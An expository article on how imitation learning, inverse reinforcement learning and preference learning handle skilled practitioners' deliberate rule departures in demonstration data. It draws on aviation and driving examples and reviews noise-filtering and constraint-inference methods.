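# Deliberate rule-breaking by skilled practitioners in training demonstrations: noise, bias or signal?

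## Justified departures and the three ways of learning from demonstrations

Many machine-learning systems learn a task from demonstrations, which are records of people doing it. These people usually work under written rules, such as a cockpit checklist or a traffic code, but do not always follow them. Skilled practitioners sometimes break a rule because the situation justifies it. The records also contain slips and corner-cutting, and usually nothing in the data distinguishes these from justified departures. A learner may treat the justified departures as noise, acquire a bias from them, or use them as a signal of when the rule should not apply.

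On January 15, 2009, a US Airways captain made a well-documented good departure from procedure on a flight that ended in the Hudson River. The Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Within about twenty seconds the captain had taken the controls and called for the checklist for a failure of both engines. Airbus had written that three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where crews have time. The eleventh step was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines cannot. The crew got no further than the ninth step, so they would not have started the unit if they had simply followed the order. But the captain had already started it at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) judged in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines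 After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) that the early start was critical because it secured the aircraft's electrical power and kept its flight computers in the mode that guards against a stall.

This is mild rule-breaking, since the captain did a listed item early and contradicted none of the items. A second case from the same flight is less clear. After switching an engine's master switch off, pilots were supposed to wait 30 seconds before switching it on again, so that the combustion chamber could air out. The gap was about ten seconds for the left engine. The first officer told investigators that by then he had concluded that little time remained before landing. He was not sure whether he had waited the full 30 seconds for the right engine. A wait cut short deliberately would look the same in the flight data as one cut short because the pilot lost count. The flight recorder did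 not register the switch, so the NTSB investigators had to infer its position from a fuel valve.

### Kinds of departure

A departure here is any action in a demonstration that breaks a stated rule or procedure. A justified departure is one that the practitioner makes on purpose because the situation gives a good reason for it, and the facts that supply the reason are its justifying context. A lapse is an unintended departure, such as a forgotten step or a misread dial. A shortcut is a deliberate departure for which convenience is the only reason.

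The psychologist James Reason made similar distinctions in his work on industrial accidents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, in which operators deliberately shut down one safety system after another to finish a test, persuaded him that errors and violations need separate treatment. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he describes four classes of violation. Routine violations follow the path of least effort, like the muddy tracks people wear across a park lawn between the planned paths. Optimising violations serve a personal aim unrelated to the task, as when a bored ship's officer passes close to another vessel to show off his handling. Both belong with shortcuts here, if "convenience" is defined broadly enough to include thrill-seeking.

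Situational violations arise when someone cannot both follow the rule and do the job. British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to hook up unless the buffers were compressed, so the only immediate way to do the job was to stand there during the push, and shunters died doing it every year. Exceptional violations, Reason's remaining class, happen in rare or novel circumstances. His example is a pipeline inspector who sees a colleague collapse in a pit full of hydrogen sulphide, jumps in after him despite being trained not to, and collapses too.

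Justified departures come from these last two classes, but as the inspector's fate shows, an unusual situation does not make a departure right. To separate right departures from wrong ones, Reason uses a finer scheme of twelve varieties of behavior, based on whether the rule suits the situation and whether the person has judged the danger accurately. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure sent staff to muster near the top of the accommodation block, in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died. A group of divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived, which Reason calls a "correct violation". He classes the Chernobyl operators' actions as "misvention", short for mistaken circumvention, which means a deliberate departure from a sound rule by people who have misjudged the hazard.

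Misventions fit awkwardly into a division between justified departures, lapses and shortcuts, because the operators did not slip and had more than convenience in mind. For a learner, though, they belong with the departures to avoid, because the situation supplied no good reason for them, whatever the operators believed. Good intentions are generally weak evidence that a departure was justified. Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, built a step-by-step method for judging departures in business records and dropped the employee's intent from it, because a good intention suggests a good departure but doesn't guarantee one. Outcomes are not much better evidence. Reason himself remarks that in military history usually only the result of the battle decides whether a commander's disobedience was correct, and by that standard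 luck can determine whether the same act counts as right or wrong.

Repetition can also turn a justified departure into a shortcut. Reason observes that workers first break a rule because the job demands it, then often find that the forbidden way is easier and make it a habit. One shunter's record might begin with justified departures and end with shortcuts, even though the movements stay the same.

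### What a log leaves out

Airlines faced this problem long before anyone trained a model on their data. Flight recorders show how often and where aircraft exceed their limits. But according to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, they omit the human behavior that led up to the event, so analysts still need pilots' reports for context. The manual recommends putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observers sort crew errors into types, including intentional non-compliance (a wilful deviation from the rules) and procedural error (the right intention, badly executed). This separates deliberate acts from lapses but doesn't distinguish justified departures from shortcuts, since both are wilful.

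Experienced pilots learn ways to save time. *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends observation both to capture this expertise and to catch "false expertise", meaning a workaround that rests on a flawed assumption about safety. According to the circular, such techniques rarely appear when an examiner is checking the pilot, because pilots then follow procedures strictly. Anyone who collects demonstrations under examination conditions should therefore expect few departures from the rules, good or bad.

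Automated comparison does no better. Conformance checking methods compare a log of events with a model of the prescribed process to find where the two differ, but according to Grohs and colleagues, they treat all deviations equally. Their own method needs up to eleven further pieces of information about a deviation to assign it to one of seven categories. One category, the "exception", is a legitimate business situation that was left out of the process model for practical reasons, which comes close to a justified departure.

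### A road with a solid line

In an invented example, drivers make 1,000 approaches along a road with a solid center line that the rules forbid them to cross. A stopped van blocks the lane in 50 of the approaches, and drivers cross the line in 45 of these. The lane is clear in the other 950, and drivers cross in 5 of these, without good reason.

| Situation | Approaches | Drivers cross | Drivers stay in lane | Experts' crossing rate |
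|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van blocks the lane | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| No van | 950 | 5 | 945 | about 0.5% |

The 45 crossings at the van are justified departures. The other 5 are lapses or shortcuts. One driver may have drifted over the line while reading a sign, and another may have cut a bend. All 50 crossings could look similar in a log of steering angles and lane positions. The 5 drivers who stayed behind the van broke no rule, and perhaps waited because traffic was coming the other way. Some traffic codes make an exception for passing stopped vehicles, but the rule here has none, so every crossing counts as a departure.

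The scene is an old one in the literature on automated driving. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) opens with a truck unloading furniture in a lane between a sidewalk and a continuous line. A driver who respects the line has to wait until the unloading is done, but in practice nobody would blame one who waited a reasonable while and then crossed safely. For *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), researchers questioned experts about a less clear case, in which an automated car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Because the cyclist is moving, the car can still reach its destination, slowly, without breaking any rule. The van in the example gives a clearer reason to cross the line, which helps when the aim is to see what a learner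 does with a departure whose merit nobody disputes.

### Behavior cloning

The most direct way to learn from the drivers is to predict what they do. Behavior cloning is supervised learning of which action the demonstrator takes in each observed situation. Write $s_i$ for the situation in the $i$-th recorded decision, as far as the data describe it, and $a_i$ for the action the driver took, here "cross" or "stay". A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. From a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can represent, behavior cloning picks the one that makes the $n$ recorded actions most probable:

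$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of a whole recorded drive is a product of two sorts of factor, the driver's choices and the road's responses to them. As *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) sets out, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the road's part drops out because it does not depend on $\pi$. When situations are few enough to list in a table, the solution is a ratio of counts:

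$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times situation $s$ occurs in the data, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ in it. The ratio has no term for the rule or for whether an action was good. It also depends heavily on what $s$ includes. If the log omits the van, the blocked lane and the clear one count as the same situation. When $N(s)$ is zero, the ratio is undefined, so a learner with no stopped vans in its data has to extrapolate.

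How close does the copy come? Foster and colleagues, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), prove a bound for a finite set $\Pi$ that includes the expert's own policy $\pi^\star$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\left(\mathbb{P}^{\hat{\pi}}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set, and $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ is the distribution of drives that policy $\pi$ produces. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. More data therefore brings the learner closer to the expert's whole distribution of behavior. Under these conditions, behavior cloning that works as intended reproduces the lapses and shortcuts as often as they occur, along with the justified departures.

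### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims at the goals behind the actions. It looks for a reward function $R$, a numerical score for what happens in each situation, that best explains why the demonstrator acted as recorded. People do not always take the best action, so the method needs some account of how their choices relate to the reward. The common choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

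$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total reward a person can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action $a'$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta \ge 0$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ choices are uniformly random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity they approach optimality, as *Human irrationality* (2021) explains. For any finite $\beta$ every action keeps some positive probability, which is why *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the model as a form of noisy optimality.

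An IRL algorithm runs this formula backwards. In the Bayesian version, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the designer starts with a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

With only two actions the model reduces to something simpler:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{cross} \mid s)}{P(\text{stay} \mid s)} = \beta\left[Q^*(s,\text{cross}) - Q^*(s,\text{stay})\right]$$

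In this form, the model can explain a crossing in two ways. Either crossing was worth more than not crossing in that situation, or it was worth less and the driver chose badly, which a low $\beta$ makes more likely. The first explanation fits a justified departure, and the second fits a lapse, though imperfectly. The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but a driver who drifts over the line while reading a sign does so regardless of the consequences. Neither explanation fits a shortcut very well, because the driver gained something by it and an algorithm may include that gain in the reward it infers.

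The exponential form is justified because it adds little to a modest assumption, that people settle for choices that fall short of the best by some average amount. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that meets this condition while assuming nothing else about the choice, with $\beta$ falling as the shortfall grows. In the two-action formula, doubling $\beta$ and halving the value gap leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine both. Most Bayesian methods have the designer set $\beta$ by hand, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wrong setting can bias the learning signal or lose it. In that paper's experiments on simulated grid worlds, the learner did best on small datasets when it assumed the expert was less rational than the expert really was. This is worrying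 for rare departures, because a lower assumed $\beta$ also makes it easier to dismiss an unusual action as a mistake.

### Preference learning

Preference learning fits a score to people's choices between pairs of options. Somebody first has to turn demonstrations into pairs, for example by showing an annotator two recorded clips of the same approach, one in which the driver crosses and one in which the driver waits. The standard model goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, as *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes. The probability that the annotator prefers clip $y_1$ to clip $y_2$ is

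$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\right)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferable to", $r(y)$ is the score of clip $y$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For recorded behavior the score of a clip is usually a sum over its time steps, the form that *PrefMoE* (2026) uses. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a scoring model $r_\phi$ to minimize

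$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(r_\phi(y_w^{(k)}) - r_\phi(y_l^{(k)})\right)$$

over $N$ comparisons, where $y_w^{(k)}$ is the clip that won the $k$-th comparison and $y_l^{(k)}$ the one that lost.

This is mathematically close to noisy rationality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the Bradley–Terry formula as the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, with the rationality coefficient fixed at 1. But in preference learning the person making the noisy choice is whoever compares the clips, whereas in IRL it is the driver, who was on the road and knew why he crossed. The survey also describes a 2017 variant by Christiano and colleagues in which annotators follow the formula nine times out of ten and otherwise choose at random. This constant error rate describes inattention better than the exponential does because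 it doesn't shrink as the stakes rise.

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing because only their difference counts. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the loss therefore shows only whether one option should rank above another in the same situation, not whether either is good in absolute terms. If annotators compare clips only at stopped vans, the model has to extrapolate a score for crossing on a clear road. The formula also assumes that one number captures everything people care about and that it doesn't matter which annotator judged a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these assumptions as often violated in practice. Both are less likely to hold for departures, because an annotator who values obeying the line and one who values getting past the van will disagree about the same two clips,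 and the formula can represent their disagreement only as a small difference in score.

### Tests for noise, bias and signal

Behavior cloning produces a policy, while IRL and preference learning produce a reward or score that a further procedure must turn into driving. The methods can be compared by having each finished system drive a fresh set of approaches, once with a van in the lane and once without. How often the system crosses the line in each case defines the outcome.

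| Outcome | Crossing rate with a van | Crossing rate without a van |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | near zero | near zero |
| Bias | any | clearly above the experts' 0.5% |
| Signal | near the experts' 90% | no higher than about 0.5% |

If the departures act as noise, the learner ignores them and never crosses the line, even behind the van. If they act as bias, the learner departs where there is no reason to, or misvalues the rule. A learned reward that penalizes crossing too little will show up in the right-hand column once a planner acts on it and crosses for some trivial gain. If the departures act as signal, the learner departs only where the reason holds. It need not copy the 5 groundless crossings, so a rate of zero on the clear road is as good as the experts' rate or better. With the van, crossing more often than the experts is also a fault if the drivers who waited did so because of oncoming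 traffic.

Testers have to keep the two rates separate because clear approaches outnumber blocked ones nineteen to one, so a single average would almost completely hide what a learner does at the van. Results can also fall between the rows. For example, a system that has learned part of the signal may cross at half of the vans and nowhere else. Testers also need to fix how the system turns probabilities into actions. A system that samples from its policy keeps the frequencies it has learned, whereas one that always takes the most probable action will always do what most drivers did in that situation.

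## The view that departures are noise to be filtered out

Most research on imperfect demonstrations assumes that an unusual action is a mistake. For example, a person steering a robot arm may overshoot the target or jerk the controls. Plain behavior cloning then trains the robot to reproduce the recorded error, which Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, regard as a fundamental limit on learning by matching what people did. The usual remedy is to find the outliers and ignore or correct them. When a driver crosses a solid line, this remedy treats the crossing as suspect simply because most drivers stay in their lane.

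### Why ignoring outliers can work

The case for filtering assumes that demonstrators usually choose good actions and that their errors are spread across many alternatives. Suppose a demonstrator has ten possible actions, chooses the right one 70% of the time and otherwise picks among all ten at random. The demonstrator then takes the right action 73% of the time and each wrong action 3% of the time. A learner that copies these frequencies errs 27% of the time, but one that always takes the most common action never errs and so outperforms the demonstrator.

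Long tasks make the difference larger. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step, the chance of getting through $t$ steps without one is $(1-\epsilon)^t$, which for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $t = 20$ is about 12%. An error may also put the learner in a situation that good demonstrations never reach. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) used this reasoning to explain why cloning gets worse on noisy data, and tested a filtering method on four simulated walking and running robots. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the true expert, a single cloned policy averaged 0.20 and the filtering method 0.75. Part of the gain came from averaging five policies, since an ensemble of five ordinary clones scored 0.44.

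### How the earlier methods discount an action

In inverse reinforcement learning, the natural place for a filter is the rationality coefficient. The standard model has one $\beta$ for all the data. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, gave every recorded action its own coefficient $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. An action with $\beta_i$ near zero is equally probable under any reward function, so it has no influence on the reward that the algorithm infers. To express the belief that most actions are reliable and a few are badly off, they wrote $\beta_i = e^{-\gamma_i^2}$ and gave $\gamma_i$ a Laplace prior:

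$$P(\gamma_i) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, e^{-\lambda|\gamma_i|}$$

This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, where an action is fully reliable, and long tails that allow for a few very unreliable actions. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior favors reliability. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability under the current reward and re-estimating the reward with less weight on unreliable actions. This puts justified departures at a disadvantage. If the current reward has no term for getting past a stopped van, for example, a crossing fits it badly and loses weight before it can change the estimate.

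Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, relied on human judgment instead. A scorer gives some of the recorded situation–action pairs a confidence $c(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy. Bayes' rule then recovers the distribution of optimal behavior from the mixed data:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = \frac{c(s,a)\,p(s,a)}{\alpha}$$

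Here $p(s,a)$ is how often the pair occurs in the data and $\alpha$ is the share of the data that is optimal. In the first of their two methods, a classifier trained on the scored pairs scores the rest, and the learner then imitates the reweighted data. The second method skips the separate scoring step. With scores on 20% of the data, both methods learned near-optimal policies in most of the simulated tasks, and adding random noise to the scores did little harm.

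Wu and colleagues argue that scorers need not be experts, because a basketball fan can judge play he could not perform himself. This is doubtful when departures are justified. Suppose a scorer knows the rule about the solid line but ignores the van, and assigns each crossing a confidence of 0.1 and each wait 0.9. At the van, the 45 crossings then have a total weight of 4.5, and so do the 5 waits. Crossings make up half the reweighted data, although 90% of the drivers crossed. This error always favours waiting, so it does not cancel out as random scoring errors tend to.

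Sasaki and Yamashina's method needs no scores because it takes its weights from the data. It first trains an ensemble of policies by ordinary cloning, each on its own portion of the demonstrations. It then trains them again, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the previous ensemble $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gave it in that situation:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)\, \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

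After several rounds, common actions have gained weight and rare ones have almost none.

A learner can also discount people instead of actions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assumed only that the data identify who gave each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, models demonstrator $i$ as a mixture of the best policy $\pi^*$ and pure chance:

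$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

$|A|$ is the number of available actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's skill in situation $s$, from 0 for random behavior to 1 for expert behavior. ILEED estimates the policy and the skills together. In a simulated obstacle task with one competent demonstrator and nine almost random ones, it earned a reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for cloning. The gain was smaller on recordings of six people operating a robot arm, where ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% across seven mixtures of operators, against 61.6% for the strongest cloning baseline. When the data included all six operators, the two methods tied at 78%. Filtering also slightly lowers performance when there is nothing to filter. In a three-part task with flawless demonstrators, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators scored 0.94.

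Skill estimates can help a system learn a justified departure that only experts make. Suppose that at a stopped van two drivers of skill 0.98 cross and six of skill 0.4 wait, with the skills fixed by how they drive elsewhere. Plain cloning crosses 25% of the time. The shared policy that best fits ILEED's formula crosses about 43% of the time, because weak drivers' choices count for less, but a system that always takes the most probable action would still wait. If ILEED estimates skill separately for each situation, it may also assign the two experts low skill at handling vans.

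### Restoring demonstrations

A more recent approach tries to repair suspect data. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, first compress the recorded states and actions with neural networks. An outlier detector then compares the density of data around each point with the density around its neighbors. They treat the half of the states and the half of the actions with the lowest outlier scores as clean. On the clean pairs, they train two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, to reconstruct an action from its state and a state from its action. These models then restore a suspect state or action from its clean partner, unless a further model estimates that the noise is small enough to leave alone. The method discards pairs in which both the state and the action are suspect.

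Chen and colleagues added random noise to 20% of the states and 20% of the actions in demonstrations of a robot arm picking up an object. A policy cloned from the noisy data succeeded in 44% of trials, and one cloned from the restored data succeeded in 91%. On a robot-hand task with noise in 40% of the data, the gain was smaller, from 46% to 52%. When the added noise was spread evenly over a range, restoration did not help (72%, against 75% for plain cloning), because evenly spread errors do not stand out from the data around them. Results also depended heavily on the cutoff. Trusting only the cleanest 40% of the data reduced success on the picking task from 91% to 33%.

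To avoid filtering out rare but necessary actions, the method uses a detector that compares each point with its neighbors. A robot arm, for example, spends most of its time moving around and very little of it grasping, and a filter that drops the grasp ruins the task. But the method filters states and actions separately, so the action filter cannot distinguish a crossing beside a van from a crossing on a clear road. If it flagged the crossings, the diffusion model would have only the waiting drivers as examples of what people do at vans, and might rewrite the 45 crossings as waits.

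Sagheb and Losey's method also goes beyond the recorded action by extrapolating to similar ones. This suits accidental errors, such as a hand overshooting its target, but not a driver's decision to cross a line, because the driver intended the recorded action.

### Noise in people's comparisons

In preference learning, the equivalent of a wrong action is a flipped label, where the annotator marks the worse option as better. Much of this work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate scoring model. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that labels flip at random and changes the loss to compensate. With $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary loss when $y_w$ is the recorded winner and $y_l$ the loser, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the corrected version as

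$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the flip rate. Averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong order cancel and the loss on the true labels remains. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the labels carry no information and the formula breaks down.

The correction makes majorities larger. If a share $q$ of the labels favors crossing at a van, the corrected loss fits a preference of $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. Suppose 30% of annotators favor crossing, because only they understand why the drivers did it, and the engineer sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. The fitted preference is then about 17%, so the correction removes almost half of the support for crossing, even though the minority was right.

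Newer methods estimate the reliability of each comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means reversed, and learns the weights together with the language model. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the model's win rate did not fall, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. The paper also proves that, with one annotation per comparison, recovering every flip requires the better option to lead by a margin on the order of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. When two options are close, a single dissenting verdict may therefore be impossible to tell from a slip. Other pairs support neither order, and according to *PLC-DPO* (2026), most noise-robust methods give them little explicit attention.

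Systematic label flips are harder to handle than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length, which created a bias toward shorter answers. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking is fragile, got worse only gradually. An annotator who always marks down rule-breaking makes errors that resemble the length-dependent flips more than the random ones.

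### What the experiments counted as noise

The results above are good evidence about the errors that the researchers studied, and most of those errors were artificial.

| Work | Source of the bad data | Deliberate departures? |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, simulation | Nearly random behavior in 10% of trajectories | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, taxis | Empty cabs and apparent detours | Yes |
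| Wu and colleagues | Two half-trained policies | No |
| Sasaki and Yamashina | Random actions, or one fixed wrong action | No |
| Beliaev and colleagues | Random actions; people of varying skill | Not separated from errors |
| Chen and colleagues | Random noise added to states and actions | No |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Flipped labels | No |

A random action has no reason behind it, so a method that successfully discards random actions has not been tested on a driver who breaks a rule for a good reason. Chen and colleagues leave even suboptimal but uncorrupted demonstrations to future work. Beliaev and colleagues used real people, but the task, moving a nut onto a rod with a robot arm, had no written rule to break.

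The closest example is the taxi data from Shenzhen, where Zheng and colleagues used more than 3,000 trajectories to learn which roads drivers prefer when they carry passengers. In the training data, 10% of the trajectories came from empty cabs or showed apparent detours. Their method predicted the routes of occupied cabs better than two alternatives did, and was also better at detecting the empty ones. But the driver of an empty cab is looking for a fare, not making a mistake, and a route that would be inefficient with a passenger may be excellent for finding one. Discounting these trips was right for the study's purpose, but the algorithm did so because they were few and fitted the common pattern badly. It would discount both dishonest and justified detours for the same reason.

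### The filter at the solid line

One simple filter drops any action that makes up less than 10% of the whole driving log. Drivers crossed the line in 50 of 1,000 approaches, or 5%, so the filter removes every crossing, including the 45 justified ones as well as the 5 bad ones. In the 950 records that remain, every driver stays in the lane, and a learner trained on them will stay in the lane too, even behind a stopped van.

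The filter fixes a fault that affected one clear approach in 190 but introduces another that affects nine vans in ten. An average score would hide the new fault, because this learner still agrees with the drivers in 95% of approaches.

### Rare cases and mislabeled ones

A lower threshold would spare these 45 crossings, but some justified departures are rarer still. A driver might cross the line once in the entire log, to make way for an ambulance. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, gives a general reason for keeping such cases. Feldman defines a model as memorizing an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to do so after training without it. A model that memorizes will also fit wrong labels, but Feldman argued that the main obstacle to accuracy is often a shortage of data on rare,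 atypical cases, not noise in the labels. Many datasets have a long tail of such cases, which are numerous when taken together. If a type of case appears once in training and comes up again later, the learner has only that one example to learn from, and a learner that does not memorize it will get the later case wrong.

A filter may be unable to distinguish a lone correct example from a lone error. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, describes mislabeled samples as statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare groups. The crossing for the ambulance and the crossing by a driver who was reading a sign are both unusual, and a learner can fit either only by memorizing it. A filter that removes examples for being unusual therefore cannot remove one and keep the other.

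The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but adds that memorization can hurt when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. None of this work concerns people breaking rules, but it does show that whether to filter depends on how many of the oddities in a log are correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the road example, 45 of the 50 crossings are justified, so keeping them all is the better choice, but if only 5 were justified, filtering them out would be better.

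### Filtering within each context

Defenders of filtering can reasonably reply that the filter at the solid line was badly designed, and that it should count how common an action is in each situation rather than in the whole log. With the same 10% threshold, the filter would then keep the crossings at the van, where they make up 90% of actions, and remove those on the clear road, where they make up about 0.5%, so that it removes exactly the 5 bad crossings.

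Sasaki and Yamashina's method already works this way, because its weights are probabilities within a situation. In a simple table of counts, each round multiplies an action's frequency by its previous probability and rescales. The crossing rate at the van rises from 90% in the first round to 98.8% in the second and almost 100% by the fifth. On the clear road it falls from about 0.5% to practically zero. The learner keeps the departure and loses the errors, which counts as signal by the tests set out earlier. But if the log omits the van, the crossing rate starts at 5%, drops to 0.3% in the second round and then falls to almost zero.

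Even when the log records the van, the procedure removes the 5 drivers who waited. If they were waiting for oncoming traffic that the log does not show, the learner will pull out in front of such traffic. Dividing the examples into narrower contexts would help, but it leaves fewer examples in each, and a situation that occurs only once has no majority to compare with.

A majority can also be wrong. Sasaki and Yamashina got worse results when the faulty demonstrator always took the same wrong action than when the errors varied, and they warn that their method may settle on the wrong behavior if errors are frequent or tightly clustered. They also assumed the same error rate in every situation, though they expect it often varies in practice. Shortcuts raise both problems, because people take them in particular places and in much the same way. If 60% of drivers cut a certain bend, five rounds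 of reweighting raise their share to 88%, and the method treats the drivers who kept to their lane as noise.

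## The view that departures bias what is learned

Filtering out departures removes the good ones along with the bad. But if all of them are kept, a learner that takes them at face value will infer that the rule is weaker than it is, or that no rule exists.

The argument is strongest when the demonstrators are skilled, because trusting them makes the bias worse. Most rules appear in demonstrations only as things people don't do, so even one instance of a driver crossing a solid line is direct evidence against the rule forbidding it. The designer will usually set the rationality coefficient $\beta$ high for an expert, so a noisily rational model assigns a low probability to the crossing being an error. If the data omit the driver's reason, the model can fit the crossing only by lowering its estimate of how much the rule matters.

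People draw similar conclusions from what they see others do. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people in the United States to judge two invented scenes. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table at a restaurant that has a tray return. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist after the diner left the tray, and more likely again if an onlooker asked the diner to take it back. Their judgments of the other scene, about littering, followed the same pattern. These were lay judgments about everyday manners, but they point to a difficulty in learning from expert departures. Nobody honks at a driver who carefully passes a stopped van, so the record includes the breach but no rebuke to show that a rule was in force.

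### One violation against a hard constraint

The bias is most extreme when the learner assumes that rules have no exceptions. Such a rule is a hard constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward, such as a preference for short routes, and look for the prohibitions that best explain why people did not take the most rewarding route. If $C$ is a set of forbidden actions, the probability of a recorded route, or trajectory, $\xi$ is

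$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

$R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, with $\beta$ absorbed into it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains nothing that $C$ forbids and 0 otherwise. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. The probability of the dataset is the product of the demonstrations' probabilities. Forbidding an action shrinks $Z(C)$, which makes the remaining trajectories more probable. The best set of constraints therefore forbids as much high-reward behavior as possible without forbidding anything a demonstrator did.

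Suppose drivers would cross the line half the time if there were no rule. Each approach in which a driver stays in the lane is then twice as probable with the constraint as without it. After 999 such approaches, the data favor the constraint by a factor of $2^{999}$, a number with 301 digits. If the driver crosses on the next approach, that factor is multiplied by zero and the constraint is ruled out. This happens even if the driver had a good reason to cross, and no amount of later compliance can reverse it.

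Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if all the demonstrations respect it, and that otherwise it may settle on a less restrictive set. Under that condition the method worked fairly well, recovering most of the constraints in a simulated grid from 100 demonstrations. It also detected an obstacle on a floor from the paths of 16 volunteers, although it wrongly marked three other spots as forbidden. One grid constraint that it missed banned a diagonal move that was too unhelpful for anyone to make anyway. The method can therefore learn only rules that people could gain from breaking, and these are the rules they are most likely to break for good reason.

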